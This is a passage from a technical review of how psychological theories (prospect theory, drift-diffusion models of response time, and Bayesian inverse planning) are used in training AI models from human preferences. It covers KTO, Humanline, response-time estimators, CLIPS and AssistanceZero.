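This is smallest exactly where $\ell$ is smallest, so random errors slow the learning but don't change its target. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves, for ordinary classification and without any psychology, that a loss of this shape tolerates uniform label noise. *RoLNiP* (2023) lists this loss among those that meet the condition for robustness and notes that the logarithmic loss, which DPO uses, does not. The proofs don't apply exactly to KTO, because its reference point moves during training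 and real raters' errors are not random. Still, they suggest why KTO could beat DPO on noisy data even if prospect theory were false.

Ethayarajh and colleagues give much the same explanation themselves. They argue that KTO does well partly because it ignores labels that are probably mistaken, and that DPO should do better when the data are clean and consistent. They also prove that the two methods can favour different answers when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the starting model is more than 58 times as likely to write B as A. The optimal policy under DPO still writes B more often, while each KTO update moves the model towards A. The proof assumes no loss aversion, meaning that the two weights are equal.

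If KTO works because it matches how people feel about gains and losses, extra weight on bad answers should help. If it works because it tolerates noise, weighting good and bad answers equally should do well. Equal weights scored better on reasoning and mathematics, but nobody appears to have run the same test with human raters as judges.

Ethayarajh and colleagues take a position in between. They define a family of "human-aware" losses, which includes DPO and a standard reinforcement learning method, and argue that these losses work partly because they reflect human biases. But the definition requires only a reference point and a value curve that never falls. The curve need not be loss-averse or S-shaped, so belonging to the family is weak evidence of a link to psychology. They also write that the curve for money gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative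 goodness of text", and that no single loss is best in every setting.

### Humanline and the weighting of probabilities

KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of what a language model might write. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) put it back in *Humanline* to explain why online training usually gives better results than offline training. Offline training uses a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models. In online training, the current model keeps writing new answers for scoring, which is slower and less stable.

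Their explanation is that a person has some sense of how likely a model is to produce answers of various quality. If prospect theory applies, this sense distorts the model's true probabilities by giving too much weight to very good and very bad answers. To maximise the value to that person, training should use examples drawn from the distorted distribution. Answers from the current model follow its true probabilities, which are fairly close to the distorted ones, while answers from a better or worse model can be far from both. They prove that if the training distribution is close enough to the distorted one, the estimate of a person's utility will be accurate. The proof doesn't show that a poor match must do harm.

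If this is right, developers could use old data and correct for perception. Humanline makes two changes to an existing method:

- **Clipping:** For each token, the program compares the current model's probability with the reference model's. If the ratio is below 0.22 or above 4.48, it cuts the ratio to the nearer limit, and the token stops influencing the update.
- **Syncing:** Every few steps, the program replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model from just before the latest update.

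They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
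| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

Humanline closed almost the whole gap to online training, and with GRPO it took less than a sixth of the time. Adding it to online training helped only a little, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, on mathematics, a small model normally trained on fresh answers at every step. Collecting them only every 64 steps made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but the Humanline version still reached 59.3% on the test, the same as the fully online model. The quality of the old data still matters. With a 27-billion-parameter model, Humanline matched online training when the old answers came from one model and fell 10 points short when they came from another.

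These results are useful engineering, but their link to human perception is weak. A reward model chose the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so no live person took part. Most of the improvement came from syncing. The argument for syncing is that the reference point should move as the model improves, and that argument doesn't involve probability weighting.

The argument for clipping starts from the weighting formula, whose constant $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 for most people. But clipping emerges only in a limit where the corresponding constants grow without bound, and the researchers chose the cut-offs of 0.22 and 4.48 because they worked best. The algorithm therefore contains no values measured from people. It also works on mathematics problems, where the reward depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may matter even there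 because the reasoning is in language. A simpler explanation is that both changes keep updates small and based on recent behaviour, which would help regardless of what people perceive.

### The evidence from money gambles

Prospect theory's validated domain is choice between gambles with stated amounts and odds, where its main patterns are solid. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, put the questions from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were smaller. This confirms which option most people choose, but not the values 0.88 and 2.25.

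Those values can give wrong predictions even for money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With the 1992 medians, the gamble has about 1.5 times the felt value of the certain million, so the formula wrongly predicts that people will choose the gamble. The students in the 1992 study had considered gambles of at most \$400. To predict the usual choice in Allais's example with the same probability weights, $\alpha$ would have to fall from 0.88 to about 0.24.

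Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested the form of the theory in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*. They collected people's choices in about 13,000 pairs of gambles, a data set known as choices13k. They then trained neural networks that combined values and probabilities as prospect theory does but could learn curves of any shape. With enough data, these networks predicted new choices better than the classic formulas. A network did better still when its valuation of each gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair. Prospect theory doesn't allow for this dependence, so changing its curves alone can't fully correct its errors.

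They also found a compact model that did nearly as well as the free network. It has two value curves and two weighting curves, and how it mixes them depends on the gambles. Prospect theory therefore captures much of what people do, but a single fixed curve, such as the one in KTO, is a simplification even when the outcomes are money. Machine learning researchers also use theories of this kind to generate artificial choices for pretraining networks that predict people's real choices.

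Loss aversion is the most disputed part of prospect theory. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* and got an average $\lambda$ of about 1.96, not far from the original 2.25. But Walasek and Stewart (2015) found in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* that the result depends on the range of amounts in the experiment. People seemed loss-averse when the possible gains ran up to twice the possible losses, as in many earlier studies. The effect disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when the losses ran higher than the gains. An average near 2 may therefore partly reflect how researchers usually set up the gambles. Gal and Rucker (2018) go further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and argue that the evidence doesn't support a general tendency for losses to outweigh gains.

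### From money to text

Applying these curves to text requires several assumptions that nobody has tested. The first is that people respond to the outcome KTO uses, which is the change in an answer's log-probability. People can see the dollars in a gamble, but raters never see this change. Someone who reads a helpful answer doesn't know whether training made it twice or a hundred times as likely, so there is no reason to expect their satisfaction to follow a curve based on that change.

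The reference point is just as uncertain. A user might compare an answer with the assistant's previous one, with another company's assistant, or with what they could have found on their own. None of these comparisons measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. If users compare an answer with the previous one, the same reply could be a gain or a loss depending on how good the previous one was.

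Users may give rare events too little weight, whereas Humanline's formula assumes they give them too much. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people who learn the odds by trying the options repeatedly tend to underweight rare events. People learn what a chat assistant is like by using it rather than by reading a list of probabilities, so a user who has seen forty good answers may underrate the chance of a disastrous one.

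Researchers could estimate loss aversion for answers by asking people to choose between an assistant that is always adequate and one that is usually excellent but occasionally terrible. They would vary the proportions of excellent and terrible answers until people had no preference. The estimate could differ between medical advice and jokes. Researchers could then train one model with the measured weights on gains and losses and another with equal weights, and have the same people compare them. The labels that KTO uses now can't supply such an estimate, because a thumbs-up doesn't record how good the answer was or how long the rater hesitated.

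## Drift-diffusion models and the time people take to choose

Someone who hesitates between two answers probably likes them about equally. Ordinary preference data records only which answer the person picked, so a slight preference looks the same as an overwhelming one. The drift-diffusion model, a psychological theory of quick decisions, relates the strength of a preference to both the choice and the time it takes. Several research groups have recently used it to learn more from each choice people make.

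Here the model interprets people's feedback. It extracts more information from each answer, but a person still has to look at the two options and choose.

### How evidence becomes a choice

In the model, a person choosing between A and B keeps a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero, rises when a moment's evidence favours A, and falls when it favours B. The person chooses A if the total first reaches the upper barrier at $a$, or B if it first reaches the lower barrier at $-a$.

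The drift $v$ is the average change in the total per second. It is positive if the person prefers A, and its size measures how strong the preference is. The barrier $a$ measures caution, since a person with distant barriers needs more evidence before choosing. Researchers usually set the amount of noise to 1, so that, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains, the drift can be read as a ratio of signal to noise. These assumptions give

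$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

When $v$ is zero, the mean time is $a^2$. Christiano and colleagues used the first formula to compare clips, with the difference in predicted reward in place of $2av$. The drift-diffusion model therefore predicts choices in the same way as standard preference learning, and it also predicts how long they take.

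Now count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Evidence grows by $v$ per second on average, so at the moment of decision it averages $v$ times the mean time. But at that moment it is always at $a$ or $-a$, so it also averages $a$ times the mean choice. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

This table sets $a$ to 1. The last column is the number of answers needed to estimate $v$ from choices alone, divided by the number needed for the same precision when response times are also available. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives the large-sample variance formulas used to calculate this ratio.

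| $v$ | Chance of choosing A | Mean time (seconds) | Answers needed without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 34 |

Choices barely distinguish the last two rows. Suppose someone answers the same question 50 times. They have a 40% chance of choosing A every time if $v$ is 2 and an 88% chance if $v$ is 3, so 50 choices of A are only weak evidence about which value is correct. The mean times differ by 0.15 seconds, nearly three times the standard error of that difference with 50 answers to each question. Response time therefore helps most when choices are almost certain, and it doesn't help when the person is indifferent.

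### Learning from choices and times together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio of mean choice to mean time to find a person's favourite item within a fixed amount of questioning time. Their system describes each item by a list of features and assumes that its value to the person is a weighted sum of them. It works in rounds:

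1. The system asks about pairs of items, often more than once, and records each choice and its time.
2. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average decision time.
3. It fits the feature weights to these ratios by linear regression.
4. It drops the items with the lowest estimated values and questions the person about the rest.

The regression gives the weights divided by $a$, which is enough to rank the items.

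The researchers tested the system on three existing data sets. In one, 42 people chose between gambles on food items. In another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack. In the last, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. On all three, the system found the favourite more reliably with response times than without them. When response times are missing, the usual remedy is to ask mostly about options that people like almost equally, but this did worse, partly because those choices take people longest.

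However, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on simulations of the 112 people rather than on the people themselves. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person and ran the system 300 times on each fitted model. The estimator assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model, and the simulations did so by construction. The result therefore shows how much response times could help if that assumption is true of real people.

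The method also needs repeated answers to the same pair, which large preference data sets rarely contain. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training loss for data in which each pair appears once. They first train a rough model of preference strength, $\hat v$, on choices alone, and a second model, $\hat t$, that predicts the mean decision time. If $c$ is the choice, $T$ is the recorded time and $a$ is 1, the obvious loss for the final model $v$ would be $(c - v\hat t)^2$. They use

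$$\big(c - (T-\hat t)\,\hat v - v\,\hat t\big)^2$$

The extra term largely cancels errors in the two preliminary models. For example, if $\hat t$ is 10% too high and $\hat v$ is 20% too high, the obvious loss gives an estimate of $v$ that is 9% too low, while the corrected loss gives one that is only 1.8% too high.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. In a simulation with 2,000 pairs, adding response times cut the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest barrier they tried and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. The effect on decisions was smaller. Regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, fell from 0.298 to 0.254 at the lowest barrier and from 0.376 to 0.309 at the highest, and the obvious loss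 did about as well. Picking the better of two options requires only the direction of a preference, so a better estimate of its strength often doesn't change which option is picked.

The largest test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that AI models made from text prompts. The method again beat learning from choices alone, but this test also contained no human response times. A scoring model called PickScore supplied the preference strengths, and the drift-diffusion model turned them into artificial choices and times.

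### Raters who disagree

Most preference data sets pool answers from many anonymous people. The majority can then choose one answer even when the average strength of preference favours the other, and collecting more choices doesn't fix this. Suppose 75 raters slightly prefer answer A, with $v = 0.5$, and 25 strongly prefer answer B, with $v = -3$. About 55 of the 100 will choose A, but the average of $v$ is −0.375, which favours B. Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time still gives a result that favours A.

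Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a formula that recovers the average even if each rater answers only once. It weights each choice according to its response time. When $a = 1$, a choice made in 0.2 seconds has a weight of 4, one made in 0.5 seconds about 1, and one made in 1 second about 0.16. The raters who strongly prefer B mostly answer fast, so their votes count for more.

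This group did test its method on recorded human decision times. In an existing data set, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller amount of money today and \$10 after a delay of between a day and a year. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared about money and delay, then averaged the results. They then tried to recover this average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target (an error of about 3.6 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone (about 6.5 degrees). Using times improved the estimate, but choices alone were already close.

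The weighting could also make the method fragile. A bored rater who clicks at random after 0.2 seconds counts about 26 times as much as a careful one who takes a second. The method assumes that all raters have the same barrier, so it treats naturally quick raters as having strong preferences. Slow readers and people working in a second language would have less influence for reasons unrelated to what they want. Li, Zhang and colleagues list bias against slower people among the risks of using response times, along with manipulation and loss of privacy.

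*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same theory to a reward model that must adapt to a new type of rater from a few examples in its input. It proves that choices alone can't always reveal what the new raters want, and that adding response times removes this limitation if the raters follow the drift-diffusion model.

### Where the model has support

The model has been validated for fast choices between two options. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* traces it to laboratory tasks in which people must pick one of two alternatives, and *Post-traumatic stress symptoms are associated with better performance* describes the decisions it covers as rapid and often implicit. Researchers have since extended it from perception to choices between simple goods. In *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, people judged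 whether dots were mainly blue or yellow and also chose between foods, and the researchers fitted the same kind of model to both tasks. John Clithero fitted the model to people's answers about the reference snack in his data set with repeated questions, then tested it on new choices between two other snacks.

Even for such choices, researchers often need a more complicated version. The model in the food study had eight free parameters, and its barriers stayed level for a while and then moved closer together. With barriers like these, a person accepts weaker evidence the longer they deliberate. The ratio of mean choice to mean time no longer equals $v/a$, because there is no single $a$.

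### Timing someone who has to read

Comparing two chat answers is a very different task. A rater who reads 250 words a minute needs more than two minutes to read two 300-word answers. The differences in decision time in the table above are fractions of a second, so a 10% change in reading speed would affect the total time far more than they do. A rater also reads one answer before the other and may find a decisive error in the last line, whereas the basic model assumes that evidence about both options arrives at a steady average rate from the start.

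Non-decision time is the time a person spends on anything except weighing the options. In the food data, it averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that failing to subtract it made little difference in their simulations. Sawarni and colleagues prove that a small error in non-decision time has only a very small effect on their estimates, but misjudging reading time by a minute isn't a small error. They acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate it from the data, but they assume the same delay for every answer.

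An unknown delay is also hard to separate from the other parameters. A person with $v = 2$ and $a = 1$ and another with $v = 1$ and $a = 2$ both choose A 98.2% of the time. Their mean decision times are 0.48 and 1.93 seconds, so accurate timing can distinguish them. But if the first person also spends 1.45 seconds reading, their mean response times are equal too. Only the spread of their response times then differs, with a standard deviation of 0.32 seconds for the first person and 1.28 for the second. Measuring that spread takes many answers from each person, and pauses to check a phone would distort it.

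Barriers vary as well, since raters get tired, or hurry when they are paid by the task. When barriers differ between raters, the estimate that Echenique and colleagues use converges to the lowest one in the group, so a small minority of hasty raters can determine the estimate for everyone. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate barrier for each type of task, interface or group of raters. To handle distraction, Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes and discarding answers given without attention, though eye tracking would be difficult with remote workers. They also removed snack choices that took less than 0.2 seconds or far longer than average.

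*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these assumptions by using only the order of the times. It compares times within groups of similar answers, such as those from one rater or about texts of similar length. If a rater took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 over another, training pushes the reward model to score the two options further apart in the faster comparison. It doesn't matter whether the rater is generally fast or slow, as long as faster answers within the group tend to reflect stronger preferences.

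In tests on simulated choices and response times, some of them generated by a drift-diffusion model, this method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone. A rival method that assumed one fixed formula for everyone did worse than the choices-only model, because the simulated raters worked at different speeds.

The researchers then tried their method on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model answers, but response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that other tasks obscured the signal, since the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices. Agreement between raters was a better guide to preference strength. Using it instead of response time raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points compared with using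 choices alone. Because the method improved with simulated response times but not with recorded ones, there is good reason to distrust the simulated gains reported by other groups.

A cleaner test would show raters one pair of answers at a time, ask a single question, and start timing only after they had read both. Such data is scarce. Echenique and colleagues note that standard data sets for training language models don't record response times.

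Even with perfect timing, the benefit for chat answers may be modest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chat answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard and people's preferences stayed the same, people would pick their preferred answer about 80% of the time. With $a$ at 1, $v$ would be about 0.7, and using response times would reduce the number of answers needed by only about a quarter. Real data mixes easy and hard comparisons, so the reduction could be larger, but it would come mainly from the easy ones.

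### Could it replace the raters?

A full simulator would have to produce a choice and a time for any two answers a policy might write. The drift-diffusion model can do this only if something else supplies $v$, because its equations contain nothing about what makes an answer good. In the image experiment, PickScore supplied $v$. For chat, the simulator would need a reward model that already predicted which answers people prefer and by how much, but developers collect human feedback to find that out. The drift-diffusion part would add realistic mistakes and hesitation, but a policy trained on the simulated choices could learn nothing about quality that wasn't in the reward model.

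That might still be useful for an assistant that has to respond to hesitation, for example by offering help when a shopper seems stuck. Its designers would need to know how drifts and barriers vary from person to person, how reading time depends on the text, and how often people stop paying attention. They would also have to account for raters who answer without having a preference, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues sometimes happens. A simulator with a fixed $v$ for every pair would represent such a rater as evenly balanced, when the choice might depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the question.

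Researchers have so far used simulated drift-diffusion raters mainly to check their own estimators, as in the food, image and *ResponseRank* experiments. Nobody appears to have trained a chat assistant on such raters and then tested it with people, so there is no measured transfer gap to report.

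## Assistants that use a Bayesian model of the person they help

An assistant working alongside someone has to infer their goal, often before they have reached it. For example, someone who sees you carry three plates to the table can guess that you'll want three forks. Bayesian theory of mind is a psychological account of how people make such guesses. It holds that they assume others act roughly sensibly towards their goals, and ask which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Some researchers have built the same inference into assistants, which use it to decide how to help.

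### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into equations. A planner starts with a goal and computes good actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

The last factor is the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The factor before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. To calculate it, the model gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a value $Q_g(s,a)$, which is minus the expected cost of reaching goal $g$ after taking that action. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a straight step cost 1 and a diagonal step cost $\sqrt{2}$. The person then chooses by the noisy rule from the slot-machine model, applied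 to whole plans:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Researchers call $\beta$, which sets how consistent the choices are, the rationality parameter. They call a person who follows the rule Boltzmann-rational.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people gave lower ratings to any goal it could have reached faster through the gap, and the model's probabilities for those goals fell too.

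The best version of the model, which allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings. However, a simple rule that considered only the dot's latest step reached 0.96, because the latest step usually pointed to the same goal as the whole path. When another 16 people judged afterwards which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier moment, the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the simple rule.

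The third experiment is better evidence that people reason about plans. In it, 23 people saw up to four of the dot's routes and then predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. A version of the model with subgoals, such as stopping at a shop on the way home, reached 0.96, while the simple rule, extended to make such predictions, reached 0.54.

These experiments tested how observers infer goals but not how people pursue them, because the researchers drew the dot's paths themselves. Matching observers' inferences may be enough for an assistant that should interpret a request as a sensible bystander would. But observers could all share the same mistaken assumptions about how people act, and an assistant that must correctly infer what someone wants needs an accurate model of that.

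### Misjudging how consistent someone is

Suppose an assistant is watching someone who wants either A or B, and it considers the two equally likely. At each step the person can go left or right. Going left is better by 1 if they want A, and going right is better by 1 if they want B. The person goes left twice.

If $\beta$ is 2, someone who wants A goes left 88% of the time and someone who wants B does so 12% of the time. Each step to the left therefore multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After two steps, the probability of A is

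$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.98$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, the same two steps raise the probability only to 0.73.

An assistant that assumes $\beta$ is 2 when it is 0.5 will be far too sure. In situations like this one, it expects to be wrong about 2% of the time but is wrong 27% of the time. Suppose that helping with the right goal gains 1, helping with the wrong goal loses 5, and asking first carries no penalty. The assistant expects to gain 0.89 by acting at once, but it loses 0.61 on average, so it would have done better to ask.

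Designers can't safely take $\beta$ from an earlier study. The best-fitting values in the three maze experiments were 2, 0.5 and 5, although the mazes were similar and all the participants came from the same university's subject pool. Baker and colleagues suggest that the value fell in the second experiment partly because the instructions said scientists were unsure how the creatures chose where to go. These values also describe only how consistent observers expected the dot to be.

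### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that, however long we watch people, their behaviour alone can't separate what they want from how irrationally they pursue it. They describe a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Someone who keeps going left may want something on the left and plan well, may want to avoid it but always choose the worst action for doing so, or may want nothing and have a habit of going left.

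The noisy-choice rule has the same ambiguity. It depends only on the product $\beta Q$, and

$$(-\beta)(-Q) = \beta Q$$

so reversing both the person's rationality and everything they value leaves every predicted action unchanged. Doubling $\beta$ and halving $Q$ also changes nothing, so a consistent person with mild preferences looks just like an erratic person with strong ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Reversing the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, and the habit explanation needs no reward. An assistant therefore needs assumptions it can't learn from behaviour, for example that people mostly try to get what they want.

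Inverse planning makes such assumptions by taking $\beta$ to be positive and choosing among a fixed set of possible goals. Under these assumptions, actions can reveal a lot, but more data may not expose an assumption that is wrong. The short-sighted walker in *Human irrationality* made a systematic mistake, not a random one, so a lower $\beta$ would only have made the system less sure of its wrong answer.

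One response is to learn people's biases from data. Hong and Bhatia describe how Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from many similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Another response is to assign people a goal. Researchers then know both the goal and the person's actions, so they can learn how one leads to the other. This works only for goals that researchers can assign and that people adopt.

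### How errors in the human model affect the inferred reward

The tiny biases that produce huge errors in Hong and Bhatia's proof are contrived. Suppose a person moves a joystick to 31.4159 degrees. The proof assumes that people who want one particular thing have an enormous preference for exactly that angle, but not for angles slightly to either side. This preference covers such a narrow range that it barely changes their overall behaviour, yet a system that doesn't know about it can infer a reward completely different from the true one.

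Their reassuring result rules out such cases. If $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers that describes the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ is the system's estimate of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person acts, $\pi^*$, and how the model predicts they will act, $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The bound holds under two conditions:

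- **One best explanation:** With a perfect human model, the data would point to a single reward.
- **Strong log-concavity:** The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount $c$. This has to hold for both the real person and the model. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

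Many ordinary biases seem to satisfy the second condition, but Hong and Bhatia also give a simple navigation task that violates it. They warn that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. It limits the squared distance between the rewards, so making the human model's error a hundred times smaller reduces the guaranteed distance only tenfold. The guarantee also depends heavily on $c$. With a divergence of 0.01, the typical distance is at most 0.2 if $c$ is 0.5, but the limit rises to 1.4 if $c$ is 0.01, which is no help when the unknown reward is a number between 0 and 1.

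A second bound covers people who are more short-sighted than the model assumes. Take a task with five actions and rewards of at most 1, in which the person values each future step at 90% of the one before and the model assumes 95%. The bound on the divergence is then 100, which is too loose to be useful.

The experimental results are more encouraging than these limits suggest. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and Bhatia trained a network to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position from the network's behaviour. They tested human models ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to the network itself. The inferred position was more accurate when the model was closer to the network. But this was an easy case, because only one number was unknown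 and a network stood in for the players.

### Inferring goals from words and actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that combines inverse planning with language. In its model of the person, they make a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, follow it with Boltzmann noise, and sometimes summarise a few of the planned steps in an instruction. The only learned part is an ordinary language model, which estimates how likely the person would be to express that summary in the words they used.

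CLIPS starts with every goal equally likely and considers a range of values for $\beta$, which protects it somewhat from the overconfidence in the example above. It then works as follows:

1. For each goal, it calculates how likely the person's actions and words would be if they had that goal.
2. It updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule.
3. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals.

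If someone asks for a red key and there are three, CLIPS can use where the person is going to decide which one to pick up. It does not treat its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. An assistant that did might infer from its own inaction that the person had a goal that required no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. They wrote the person's actions and instructions themselves. In the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the actions. A hundred people, each judging 15 puzzles as bystanders, gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for how to help.

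CLIPS also helped more efficiently in the puzzles, where plans from the alternative methods were 26% to 68% longer. But the player receiving help was simulated and followed the same kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The people in the study only watched, so the results show that CLIPS interprets a scene much as observers do, but not that it would help a real player, whose actions might fit that assumption less well.

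CLIPS plans each response when it needs one, so it has no trained policy. It checks every possible goal, which is practical for four gems but not for a task with millions of goals. It also cannot ask a question when it is unsure.

### Training an assistant to build houses in Minecraft

CLIPS is an approximate solution to an assistance game. In such a game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward

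$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\theta$ describes the goal. Only the person knows $\theta$. The assistant's score depends on the true goal and not on the person's approval, so it gains nothing by merely appearing helpful. It also has a reason to find out what the person wants.

Developers usually train such an assistant by fixing a model of the person and searching for the assistant that works best with it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the building game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

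With standard reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most of its actions early in training were wrong. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, the researchers' method, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house.

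Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. This penalty is lowest, on average, when the predictions match the Bayesian ones, so training pushes the network towards them even though it never applies Bayes' rule explicitly. Those predictions are right for the simulated person, and an inaccurate human model would therefore mislead the assistant about real people, much as the wrong $\beta$ did in the example with two goals.

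Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, four of which appear in the table. The two rational builders learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, without human data. The first approximates Boltzmann rationality. The imitation model learned from 18 sessions with five people. The last combines the imitation model with a search for actions that bring the house closer to completion. The prediction error measures how badly each model predicted the actions of people building alone.

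| Model | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Rational, with search | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

If the error uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the imitation model with search typically assigned a probability of about 14% to the action a person took. The approximately Boltzmann model assigned it about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing at random among the game's roughly 20,000 actions. A noisier version would have done better, since a model can only do worse than random guessing by putting too much probability on the wrong actions. Still, this is direct evidence that the rational models described people's actions badly.

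The researchers also trained one assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the rational models did worst, and those trained with imitation and search did best. These comparisons used only simulated people.

The final assistant therefore trained with the model that combined imitation with search. In simulation, it cut the number of blocks the person had to place or remove by 27%, from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper cut it only to 241.

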